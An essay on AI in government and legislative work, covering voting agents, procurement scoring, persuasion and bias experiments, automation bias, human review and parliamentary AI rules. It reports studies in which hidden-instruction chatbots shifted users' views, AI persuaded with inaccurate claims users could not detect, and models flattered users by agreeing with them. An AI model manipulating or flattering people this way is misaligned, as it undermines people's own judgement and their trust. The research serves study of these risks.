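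César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective behaviour, went further in a 2018 talk on replacing politicians. He argued that direct democracy fails largely because people don't have time to study every bill, and proposed giving each citizen a software agent that learns their views and votes on their behalf. Unlike Miller's plan, this wouldn't put one machine in charge of everybody. People could choose among competing agents, see how theirs intended to vote, and overrule it. He suggested starting with small experiments.

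Hidalgo and two colleagues, Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, later tested part of the idea. They trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election, then had the models predict choices that weren't in the training data. The models did better than assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. In an early version of the paper, the models' accuracy was 69% to 76%.

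That accuracy would be impressive for a pollster but worrying for an agent that casts votes, since about one vote in four would be wrong. In a large group, the errors partly cancel out if the agents predict supporters and opponents equally well. Suppose 55% of voters support a bill and the agents predict 75% of each side correctly. Then 52.5% of the agents' votes would be in favour (0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25), and the bill would still pass. But if they predicted 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents correctly, support would fall to 47.5% (0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20), and a bill that most voters wanted would fail.

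Agents may predict some groups' choices less accurately than others'. The early version of the paper found that the models did better with liberal and college-educated people. Hidalgo could reply that current representatives also understand educated constituents best. He could add that citizens could correct their agents, but people who have no time to read bills may not have time to check an agent's votes.

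### Who controls the machine?

The people who configure a program can be bribed even though the program itself can't. In a hypothetical tender, bidder A scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and bidder B scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. If both count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. Someone who knows the likely bids could pick the winner by choosing the weights, even if the program then applied them correctly.

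Automation also concentrates this power. If 50 officials each evaluate 20 tenders, bribing one of them affects 20 contracts, while one engineer with access to a shared scoring program could affect all 1,000. Kayser-Bril argues that a black box would suit corrupt officials because they could change its code or training data to favour certain companies without leaving a trace. He expects Diella to outlast other political avatars for this reason.

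Defenders can answer much of this criticism. The government could publish the weights before anyone bids, log every change, and let losing companies recalculate their scores. These steps work well for price but less well for quality if a language model produces the quality score. If the model gives a 200-page proposal an 85, the bidder can repeat the arithmetic without learning why the other proposal scored higher.

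Corruption could also enter through the training data. Brojka warns that a system trained on past tenders would learn to favour companies that had won through hidden corruption, and would make those choices look legitimate. She recommends removing suspect tenders from the data first. This is difficult because the best-hidden corruption is the least likely to have raised suspicion.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that a machine might lack the right to rule even if it were honest and accurate. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He builds on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that knowing the right answer doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, and that the people who have to obey a decision also need a procedure they can reasonably accept.

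Danaher argues that for a public decision to be legitimate, the people it affects should be able to understand how it was made and take some part in making it. Algorithms make this harder when people can't follow how they work. So as governments rely on them more, public decisions may become less legitimate even if the results improve. He considers resisting such systems, which would mean giving up their benefits, and adapting to them by adding human review or helping people understand them. He doubts that either will fully work.

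Someone who cares only about results will reject the first step, but their objection is much less plausible when people disagree about what would count as a good result. If a machine halved road deaths by timing traffic lights, perhaps few people would mind that they couldn't follow its reasoning. More would probably mind if it decided whether to close a village school to pay for a bypass. A parent who loses that argument can at least try to persuade the council next year, provided she knows what its reasons were.

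Danaher's argument is also weaker where people already understand little about how decisions are made. Most losing bidders in Albania probably didn't know how officials chose the winners of rigged tenders. A program with published rules might give bidders more grounds to challenge a decision than they have now, so his objection applies more to opaque systems than to automation in general.

The remaining objection is that nobody can vote the machine out. The decrees make Rama responsible for Diella, and Albanians can vote against him. Cheyenne's voters could likewise have removed Miller at the next election. The objection would be stronger if a politician blamed the machine and voters believed him, or if every candidate planned to keep the same system. It has less force in the UAE, where the cabinet doesn't face an election with or without an AI adviser.

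Courts can also punish a corrupt official in a way they can't punish software like Diella. Albanian prosecutors could ask a court to put AKSHI's director under house arrest.

An AI system would provide much of the same benefit in procurement if it only flagged suspicious bids and left the decision to officials. Brazil's government auditors built a program called Alice that looks for signs of fraud in tenders. A bribed official can ignore a warning, but if it is on record, he may have to explain why. Criminals would then have to corrupt both the official and the people who run the program, whereas a system that awarded contracts alone would give them a single target.

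### What people say they want

Support for AI decision-makers depends heavily on the question asked. In 2019 researchers at IE University in Spain found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Two years later the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against.

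Opinion may have shifted in those two years, but the later question also combined two proposals. Someone who thinks there are too many politicians could say yes without wanting an algorithm to pass laws. The question also didn't specify how the AI would vote, who would control it or whether anyone could overrule it. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, which gives each national figure a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The exact numbers therefore aren't reliable, but the gap between Spain and Britain is real.

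People are more cautious when asked how much influence AI should have. In three studies of British respondents, published in 2024, Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than human decision-makers. In the survey described earlier, people in Britain and Japan were also much more willing to let MPs use AI than to let AI decide.

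In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked each of 572 people to judge one of three ways for the European Union to make decisions: politicians alone, AI alone, or both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the joint arrangement as highly as politicians alone for the fairness of its process and the quality of its results. They tended to see AI alone as illegitimate.

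The IE University surveys and the experiment by Starke and Lünich date from before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable chatbot. Their participants did not have to live with the results of an AI's decisions. The finding about joint decisions is encouraging for offices that use AI as an assistant. But in a joint arrangement, a minister could reject half of the system's proposals or sign them all, and people might judge the two very differently.

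## Does the person who signs still decide?

A minister who signs every proposal from an AI system may have considered each one and agreed with it. Or she may have lost control, either because the system shaped her view before she decided or because she stopped checking its work properly. She has the final say in each case, and outsiders can't tell from her signature which one it is.

Influence is the harder of the two to judge. Everyone who advises a politician influences her, and nobody thinks a lobbyist with a good argument has made the decision for her. It matters how strong the influence is, whether she notices it, and whether she would accept it if she did.

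### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

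Independent judges rated the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Each effect was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

The assistant also changed what people thought, though less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

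Laziness explains only part of this. The text of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, but the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few of them noticed the slant. Only 10% of people who shared the assistant's opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it found its suggestions unbalanced.

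Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the shift, because the groups differed from their first sentence onwards. They suggest that writing an opinion down may lead people to adopt it. The MP Lizzi Collinge, for example, works out what she thinks by writing replies. If an assistant supplies half of her letter on assisted dying, she may later mistake the opinion in that half for her own.

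### Biased advice on a budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a task closer to a politician's. Each played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then set the final version. The chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, had hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

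Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved 6.6% out of public safety and added 5.0% to education. Participants exchanged only about five messages with the chatbot on average.

They also discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The liberal chatbot reduced both parties' support for conservative causes, and the conservative one reduced their support for liberal causes. But the liberal chatbot didn't raise support for liberal causes more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also raised it in both parties. The neutral chatbot had refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political questionnaire. So a model can look neutral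 in a test and still change people's opinions on subjects they know little about.

About 54% of the people given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but it seems to have influenced them as much as those who didn't. That result is tentative, since Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only at the end and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. Still, an office shouldn't count on a notice saying "this tool may be biased" to protect anyone. People who said they knew more than most about AI were less affected on one measure, but other differences may explain this.

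The three chatbots used similar rhetorical techniques and differed mainly in emphasis. The conservative one wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one wrote about equality and vulnerable residents. A mayor could check every sentence of such advice and find nothing false.

Imagining that the mayor is told about the hidden instruction helps show whether advice like this replaced her judgement. If she would then put the money back into education, it was the chatbot's slant that had changed her budget. If she would look at the arguments again and keep the new budget, they persuaded her, as a good adviser's might have.

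### Chatbots that argue a case

Neither experiment shows whether a chatbot has more influence than a skilled human adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made that comparison, with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

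The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare. They moved participants 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved participants a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, they still lost by 4.1 points. People who had talked to AI also gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the comparison group, while professional canvassers raised gifts by about 7 pence.

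AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, so its strength seems to come largely from the amount of information it can supply. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were almost unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

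*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and likewise finds that factual detail mattered more than model size. Results are mixed on whether tailoring arguments to a person helps, which is relevant to an office that has given its chatbot the member's priorities and red lines.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a member might talk to a chatbot on Monday and vote on Tuesday, before the effect has had time to fade. The experiments also don't show what happens to somebody who discusses pensions with the same chatbot every week for years.

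In these experiments, the AI was instructed to persuade, which an office's chatbot normally isn't. But a legislator who asks a chatbot to make the case for a bill is giving it much the same instruction. A supporter of using AI could reply that a legislator should change her mind when she learns 37 relevant facts. That is right if the facts are true and fairly chosen. She would have to check this herself, because facts can persuade her without being either.

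### Which way do chatbots lean?

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that most of the models leaned left. Asking a model for a neutral answer reduced the perceived slant. The study measured perceptions, so it can't show whether an answer was wrong, and an accurate answer about climate change may look left-wing to some readers. Developers have since replaced many of the models.

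Models also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five leading chatbots all did this, and that people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that matched their views over a correct one. In a 2025 study of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did.

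A member who asks a chatbot "Why will landlord licensing fail?" will probably get a list of reasons it will fail. Her opponent, asking why it will succeed, will get the opposite list, and both may feel that an impartial source has confirmed their view. A chatbot's political slant and its tendency to agree with the user can also favor different answers. A conservative member may get a left-leaning answer to a neutral question and a conservative one once she reveals her opinion. Her staff can check for both problems by asking the same question three times, as a supporter, as an opponent and without a stated view, and comparing the answers.

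### Would legislators react the same way?

All three sets of experiments used people who take online studies for pay. Legislators should be somewhat better protected because they know some subjects well, lobbyists try to persuade them every week, and their party usually has a position.

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion only a little. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outdid human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few participants had opinions on. A member is likewise unlikely to have an opinion on most amendments, except on the few topics she has worked on for years.

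Political experience isn't a reliable defence either. In a study published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision-making tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to several common errors, including being swayed by how a choice was worded. The study didn't involve AI, but it gives us a reason to doubt that legislators would be immune to a slanted briefing.

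Junior staff may be more exposed to these effects than the member, because they do much of the drafting and often work on unfamiliar subjects. They have more at stake than paid study participants but less time, so the effects probably run in the same direction in a legislator's office, though their size there is unknown.

A small effect could still matter if many offices use the same model. A bill that would fail by 205 votes to 195 would pass if the model's slant changed the minds of six opponents, or about 3% of them. This is more likely on a free vote than when party whips have told members how to vote.

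### Following advice against the evidence

Weak checking is the second way to lose control. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that trusting a machine too readily (automation bias) leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, as when a caseworker sends a letter with the wrong appeal deadline. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when an intern doesn't open an email about an eviction because the sorting program didn't mark it as urgent.

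People skip checks most often when they have a lot on their minds, according to research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Legislators and their staff have a lot on their minds on most voting days.

But automation bias isn't universal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

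The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also found selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

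The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert. If so, that alertness might wear off, and it might not exist in an office that has never had such a scandal.

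These results show that people didn't trust an algorithm *more* than an expert, but they may have trusted both too much. The participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas someone approving chatbot drafts usually has to find it. Selective adherence is perhaps the greater danger in casework. If a chatbot's summary suggests that a constituent is exaggerating, staff may check the summary less carefully when she comes from a group they already distrust.

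### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

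He argues that none of the three works. An organisation can satisfy the first by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and are harsher when the defendant is Black. Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight.

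Green thinks such rules can make things worse by reassuring people that a poor system is safe to adopt, and by moving the blame from those who chose it to the staff who operate it. In a legislator's office, a chief of staff might buy a drafting tool, give an intern hundreds of drafts to approve and blame the intern for the first serious mistake.

One of Green's examples is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the prediction when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score serves no purpose if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, a better safeguard than the judge's discretion is needed. The same dilemma applies to a chatbot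 that recommends how a legislator should vote, but much less to one that drafts letters, because a draft can save time without changing what the letter says.

He proposes instead that an agency should justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get approval after a public review. An office with five staff couldn't run the trials needed for that evidence, but a parliament that buys the same tool for all its offices could.

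Staff do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. When a fault made the program display some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the right ones, even when overriding a score needed a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result but cites other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

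The hotline staff had their own information to compare with the score, and that probably made the difference. A caseworker who has spoken to a constituent also has such information, but an intern who sees only the draft doesn't. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which nobody can verify when they are made, whereas a reviewer can check a letter's deadline against the official guide in a minute. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions, and mentions elected officials as a group for whom this matters. That should help, but only if the member reads her own letters.

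### Checking what a language model wrote

Recent experiments on text from language models are less encouraging than the hotline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a model's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. None of the methods for helping them gave an overall advantage. In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones, after doing their own research online, possibly because they searched for and found evidence that the model was right.

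*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) looked at how people judge answers that contain errors such as invented references and false assumptions. People missed errors because they sounded plausible and took a lot of work to check. This workload probably made the study's own evaluators less attentive.

Reviewers may also think they understand a draft better than they do. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood the material well, even though they learned the least. A staffer could approve a clear briefing on pension credits in good faith and then be unable to answer the member's first question about it.

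Telling people to check may help. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that users often miss errors in fluent text unless explicitly asked to check the facts. But Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite training and clear instructions to verify. Giving an instruction takes little effort, so an office should do it, but it shouldn't rely on it.

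None of this work measured how many mistakes a caseworker finds in a letter to a constituent. The email experiment by Fu and colleagues didn't either, because the researchers hadn't put any errors in the drafts.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an office's chatbot writes 400 drafts a week and 12 of them (3%) are seriously wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of these stops eight or nine and misses three or four. At two minutes a draft, reviewing them all takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, a third of a 40-hour week. Over a working year of 50 weeks, the office still sends about 180 seriously wrong letters.

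A better model makes fewer errors, but the reviewer may then become less attentive because she reads draft after draft without finding any. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

The table shows how the two changes combine. All the figures are invented, and the reviewer always spends two minutes on each of the 400 drafts.

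| Drafts seriously wrong | Errors a week | Share caught | Errors sent a week | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 70% | 3.6 | 1.6 hours |
| 1% | 4 | 70% | 1.2 | 4.8 hours |
| 1% | 4 | 40% | 2.4 | 8.3 hours |
| 1% | 4 | 10% | 3.6 | 33 hours |

If the error rate falls from 3% to 1%, constituents are better off unless the reviewer's success rate drops to 10%. Wolfe's volunteers stayed well above that. When tools were rare, they missed a larger share of them but far fewer in total. So reviewers' tendency to pay less attention when errors are rare is no reason to prefer a worse model. But it does make review look like a waste of time, since catching each error now takes a day's work or more, and a busy office will be tempted to drop it.

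The office also can't tell from its records how well the review works. In the last row, the reviewer catches two errors every five weeks. In another office, the chatbot might make only two errors in that time and the reviewer might catch both. The two logs would look identical, though the first office sends 18 seriously wrong letters and the second sends none.

### What makes review work better?

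Deciding before seeing the machine's advice has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with several such measures, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff may well resist those designs. A member could write down how she expects to vote, and why, before she opens the chatbot's briefing. If she changes her mind, she can then see which argument changed it. She could spend a few minutes on this before a vote on closing a hospital, but not for each of 400 letters.

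Asking for opposing arguments has mixed results. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, people who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong. They had no overall advantage, though, so the arguments may also have made them doubt some correct answers. That is a drawback when a question has a correct answer, such as whether an appeal is due on 3 July. It matters less for a vote on the hospital, where there is no single correct answer and the member needs to hear both sides anyway. The model can still produce weak arguments against its own answer, so the best opposing case usually comes from an actual opponent.

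Links to sources help if they make checking easier. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output takes little effort compared with doing the task alone. The person signing can easily check a deadline if the draft links to the sentence that states it, but a list of ten reports is harder to check and may make the draft look better researched than it is.

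An office can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models that review scientific papers this way. The researchers changed a number so that it contradicted the results, strengthened a claim beyond the evidence, or reversed a conclusion. In letters, staff could change a deadline from one month to two, turn "I will ask the minister" into "I will make sure", or reverse the member's position on a bypass.

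If staff plant ten errors a week in the drafts and the reviewer finds 70 of the first 100, she is probably catching between 61% and 79% of errors like those. Planting errors may also keep her alert by making them more common. If the model gets 1% of drafts wrong, ten planted errors a week raise the share of wrong drafts she sees to more than 3%. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to their screens, but there is no direct evidence yet that this works for letters. The program has to block the planted drafts so that the ones she misses don't reach constituents.

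Staff could instead use the 13 hours and 20 minutes that the quick review takes to check a sample in depth, spending 20 minutes on each of 40 drafts. Even if they caught 95% of the errors in those, they would find only about one of the week's 12, and the other 11 would go out. But after ten weeks they would have a fairly good estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong and on which subjects. Sampling suits a tool like Consult better, because one wrongly sorted consultation response does little harm.

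An office can prevent more harm in the same hours by concentrating on the drafts that could do the most damage. Suppose 60 of the 400 mention a deadline, an entitlement or a promise, and these contain nine of the 12 serious errors. Staff spend ten minutes on each of the 60 and use the remaining time to check ten of the others in depth. If they again catch 95% of the errors in the drafts they check, about 3.4 errors a week still get through, hardly fewer than before. But errors about deadlines, entitlements and promises fall from 2.7 a week to about one every two weeks. Staff should pick the 60 by a simple rule, such as checking any draft that contains a date, a sum of money or the words "I will", because a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong may also fail to flag the letter for checking.

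## What rules exist, and how can an office keep to the boundary?

Most legislatures let each office decide which drafts to check. The rules they have written mostly limit what staff may type into a chatbot and give much less guidance on what a member may do with the answer.

### Congress and Kansas

The US House adopted its AI policy in September 2024. The year before, it had given 200 staffers licences for one AI tool in return for reports on how they used it. According to the Committee on House Administration, the policy defines permitted and prohibited uses, sorts new uses by risk, and comes up for review at least once a year.

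The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports on the POPVOX Foundation's review of both chambers' internal guidelines. House staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. A manager must approve more ambitious uses, such as writing to constituents or drafting the member's talking points. In August 2026, The Washington Post reported that the current guidance bars staff from entering constituents' information into AI tools and from using them to make deepfakes, take personnel decisions or finalise legislation.

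A staffer knows whether she has typed in a constituent's name, but it is harder to tell whether a chatbot has finalised a bill. If the chatbot writes an amendment and she moves one comma, the rule is satisfied because a person made the final edit, even though the chatbot determined what the amendment says.

In theory, staff who break the House rules can lose access to AI tools or their jobs, and even face fines or prison. But nobody the Post asked knew of any case of formal discipline, and a former senior aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as a "free-for-all". The House relies on staff to report colleagues or themselves, but most of those interviewed didn't know the rules.

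About half of the 6,000 Copilot licences that the House bought are in use. Staff who don't use Copilot may be using ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which the House also allows and which are more useful for partisan work.

The Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work in March 2026. It hasn't published its rules, but POPVOX found that they advise staff not to enter personal information or details of physical security. The Senate hasn't approved Claude. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX says in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) that aides from the two chambers who work on the same bill may therefore not have the same tools, and that some members have banned AI from their offices completely.

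Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has one of the stricter policies among those that still allow AI. Her staff may use it to speed up their work but not to produce "final products" such as floor speeches. They must take training and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also carries out unannounced spot checks to see whether staff follow the policy.

Kansas legislators have no rules on chatbots, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Some legislators use chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. In February 2026 the state's House voted on 113 bills in two days. Reading each for ten minutes would have taken almost 19 hours, and a rule on chatbots wouldn't have given legislators more time. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who reads the testimony herself, thinks the pace leaves many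 colleagues no choice but to use chatbots.

The Kansas Legislature's technology chief, Altaf Uddin, opposes using AI to draft bills for now, because adding or dropping a single "not" can reverse what a law means. But he can only keep AI out of the legislature's own software, and a member can still paste in a clause from ChatGPT.

### The European Parliament and the IPU

*European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the European Parliament's staff, use AI every day. According to TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, staff have to mark documents they produce with it as "AI-assisted" and keep sensitive information out of AI tools. Members (MEPs) don't have to disclose anything.

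In July 2026 several European Parliament committee chairs complained about a surge of amendments that seemed to come from chatbots, some of which cited laws that don't exist. They asked the secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, for guidelines, according to 24sata's *EU parlament uvodi vlastitu AI platformu*. In AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026), he recounts that ChatGPT gave an MEP a wrong answer to a legal question, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. A chatbot can save its user time by creating work for others, which a member won't notice if she looks only at her own office.

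The Parliament is building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, so that members stop pasting draft laws into public tools. Some of the platform's models run on the Parliament's own systems and others on outside ones, so staff will still need to know which model they are using. Commercial chatbots will stay available for less sensitive tasks.

Chiocchetti promised new guidelines in November. He summed them up as disclosing AI use, keeping sensitive material out of public tools, and checking everything before it leaves your desk, because your name is on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that the Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to bind MEPs.

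Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, told Politico that using AI is his colleagues' choice and that he understands it given their workload, though he regards this work as what voters elected them to do. At present, researchers have to label AI use even in a briefing that only their boss will read, but MEPs are exempt and can table unlabelled amendments that hundreds of people will vote on. Although one defence of the exemption is that MEPs answer to voters and not to the administration, voters can't hold members to account for AI use they don't know about, and a label doesn't restrict what members may propose.

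The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines, announced in December 2024 (IPU, 2024), are not binding. They recommend starting with small pilots that have clear benefits and manageable risks. The levels of oversight they describe include a human in the loop, who approves every decision, and a human on the loop, who monitors a system as it runs. The IPU concedes that having a human in the loop isn't always feasible when the volume is high. It advises parliaments to write down measurable standards for a system's behaviour and to name a post or body that can withdraw a system that doesn't meet them. Its checklist also calls for IPU members to set rules on disclosing AI use in lawmaking.

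| Body | Permitted tasks | Data | Disclosure | Review | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Internal work; letters and talking points with approval; no deepfakes, personnel decisions or final legislation | No constituent information | No duty reported | A manager approves some uses | Up to dismissal, fines or prison; no known case |
| US Senate | Routine work with three approved chatbots | No personal or physical security information | No duty reported | Largely up to each office | No known case |
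| Senator Slotkin's office | Anything short of final products | No personal information about constituents or the senator | No duty reported | Unannounced spot checks | None reported |
| Kansas Legislature | No limits | No limits | None | None | None |
| European Parliament staff | Drafting and research | No sensitive information | "AI-assisted" label | Checks before release, under the planned guidelines | None reported |
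| MEPs | No binding limits | Planned guidelines only | None yet | Planned guidelines only | None yet |
| IPU guidelines | Low-risk pilots first | Strong protection of personal data | Recommended | Depends on the system's risk | Withdrawal of the system |

The bodies that have rules agree most on protecting data and least on disclosure. None is known to forbid a member from asking a chatbot how to vote and following its recommendation.

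### Dividing up the work

An office that wants to rule this out has to do so itself. The POPVOX Foundation's template for congressional offices, *Generative AI Use Policy*, is a good place to start. It forbids staff to let AI replace human judgement on policy positions, votes, the outcome of constituents' cases, hiring, or the final edit of anything public. Staff sign the policy, are responsible for whatever they approve, and must report suspected misuse.

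The template is stricter than the House in barring staff from giving a chatbot any draft legislation that isn't yet public, which rules out most help with writing a bill. An office could relax this if its legislature provides a secure system. The template has no rules on notifying constituents, keeping records, sampling outputs or withdrawing a tool that goes wrong, so an office has to add them.

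This table divides the work of a fictional office with a member and five staff. A real policy would list people's names in the third column.

| The chatbot may | Tasks | Who answers for it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Giving opening hours; sending an approved reply to a campaign's standard email; moving a case up the queue | Office manager | Fixed wording or an easily reversed step |
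| Draft | Policy letters, letters to agencies, summaries, speeches, amendments | Whoever would otherwise have written it | That person reads it and can rewrite it before anyone relies on it |
| Not touch | Votes, new policy positions, refusing or closing a case, hiring and discipline | The member; a senior caseworker for cases | A person decides and records the reason |

Under these rules, a chatbot may summarise a bill and set out the arguments on both sides, but it may not recommend a vote. A member may find that too strict, since she can take advice from anyone else, but she wrote the rule and can set it aside for a particular vote. Having to do so openly makes it harder for her to slip into the habit of following the chatbot.

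A name in the third column only helps if that person has time for the job. Suppose the legislative correspondent has five hours a week to check letters and needs five minutes for each, so he can check 60 a week. If the chatbot drafts 200, he either builds up a backlog or gives each letter 90 seconds, so the office should set the chatbot to stop at 60 a week. Each person named also needs a deputy, and the chatbot should stop drafting when both are away.

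### Limiting what it can reach

Even a tool that only staff use shouldn't get case files unless the legislature has approved it for them.

Taking out names reduces the risk but doesn't always make someone anonymous. In a small village, "a man who had a stroke and moved house in March" may be enough for a neighbour to recognise him.

Staff can use AI without opening a chatbot, because suppliers add it to ordinary software. In 2023 the Committee on House Administration realised this was happening in programs House offices already used. The European Parliament switched off built-in AI on official devices in 2026 because its technicians couldn't guarantee where the data would end up. The disabled features included email summarising, according to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. An office that forbids pasting letters into ChatGPT may be sending the same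 letters to another company each time someone clicks "summarise". Someone in the office should list these features and keep them off until the office has approved them.

### Telling constituents

Someone who talks to a chatbot directly should learn from the first line that it is a chatbot, and see a phone number and the hours when a person answers. The notice on a letter should describe how the letter was produced. "AI-assisted" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling or that it wrote the whole letter. This invented footer is more informative: "A chatbot drafted this letter from Ms Khan's published statements. Her staff checked it. To speak to one of them, call this number." The footer would be false if nobody had checked the letter, so adding it also reminds staff to check.

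An office should also tell people that a program helps sort their messages, since sorting can delay help without their noticing. It can do this in the automatic acknowledgement, and also ask anyone with a deadline that week to phone. Someone whose email was sorted wrongly then has a way to correct the mistake in time.

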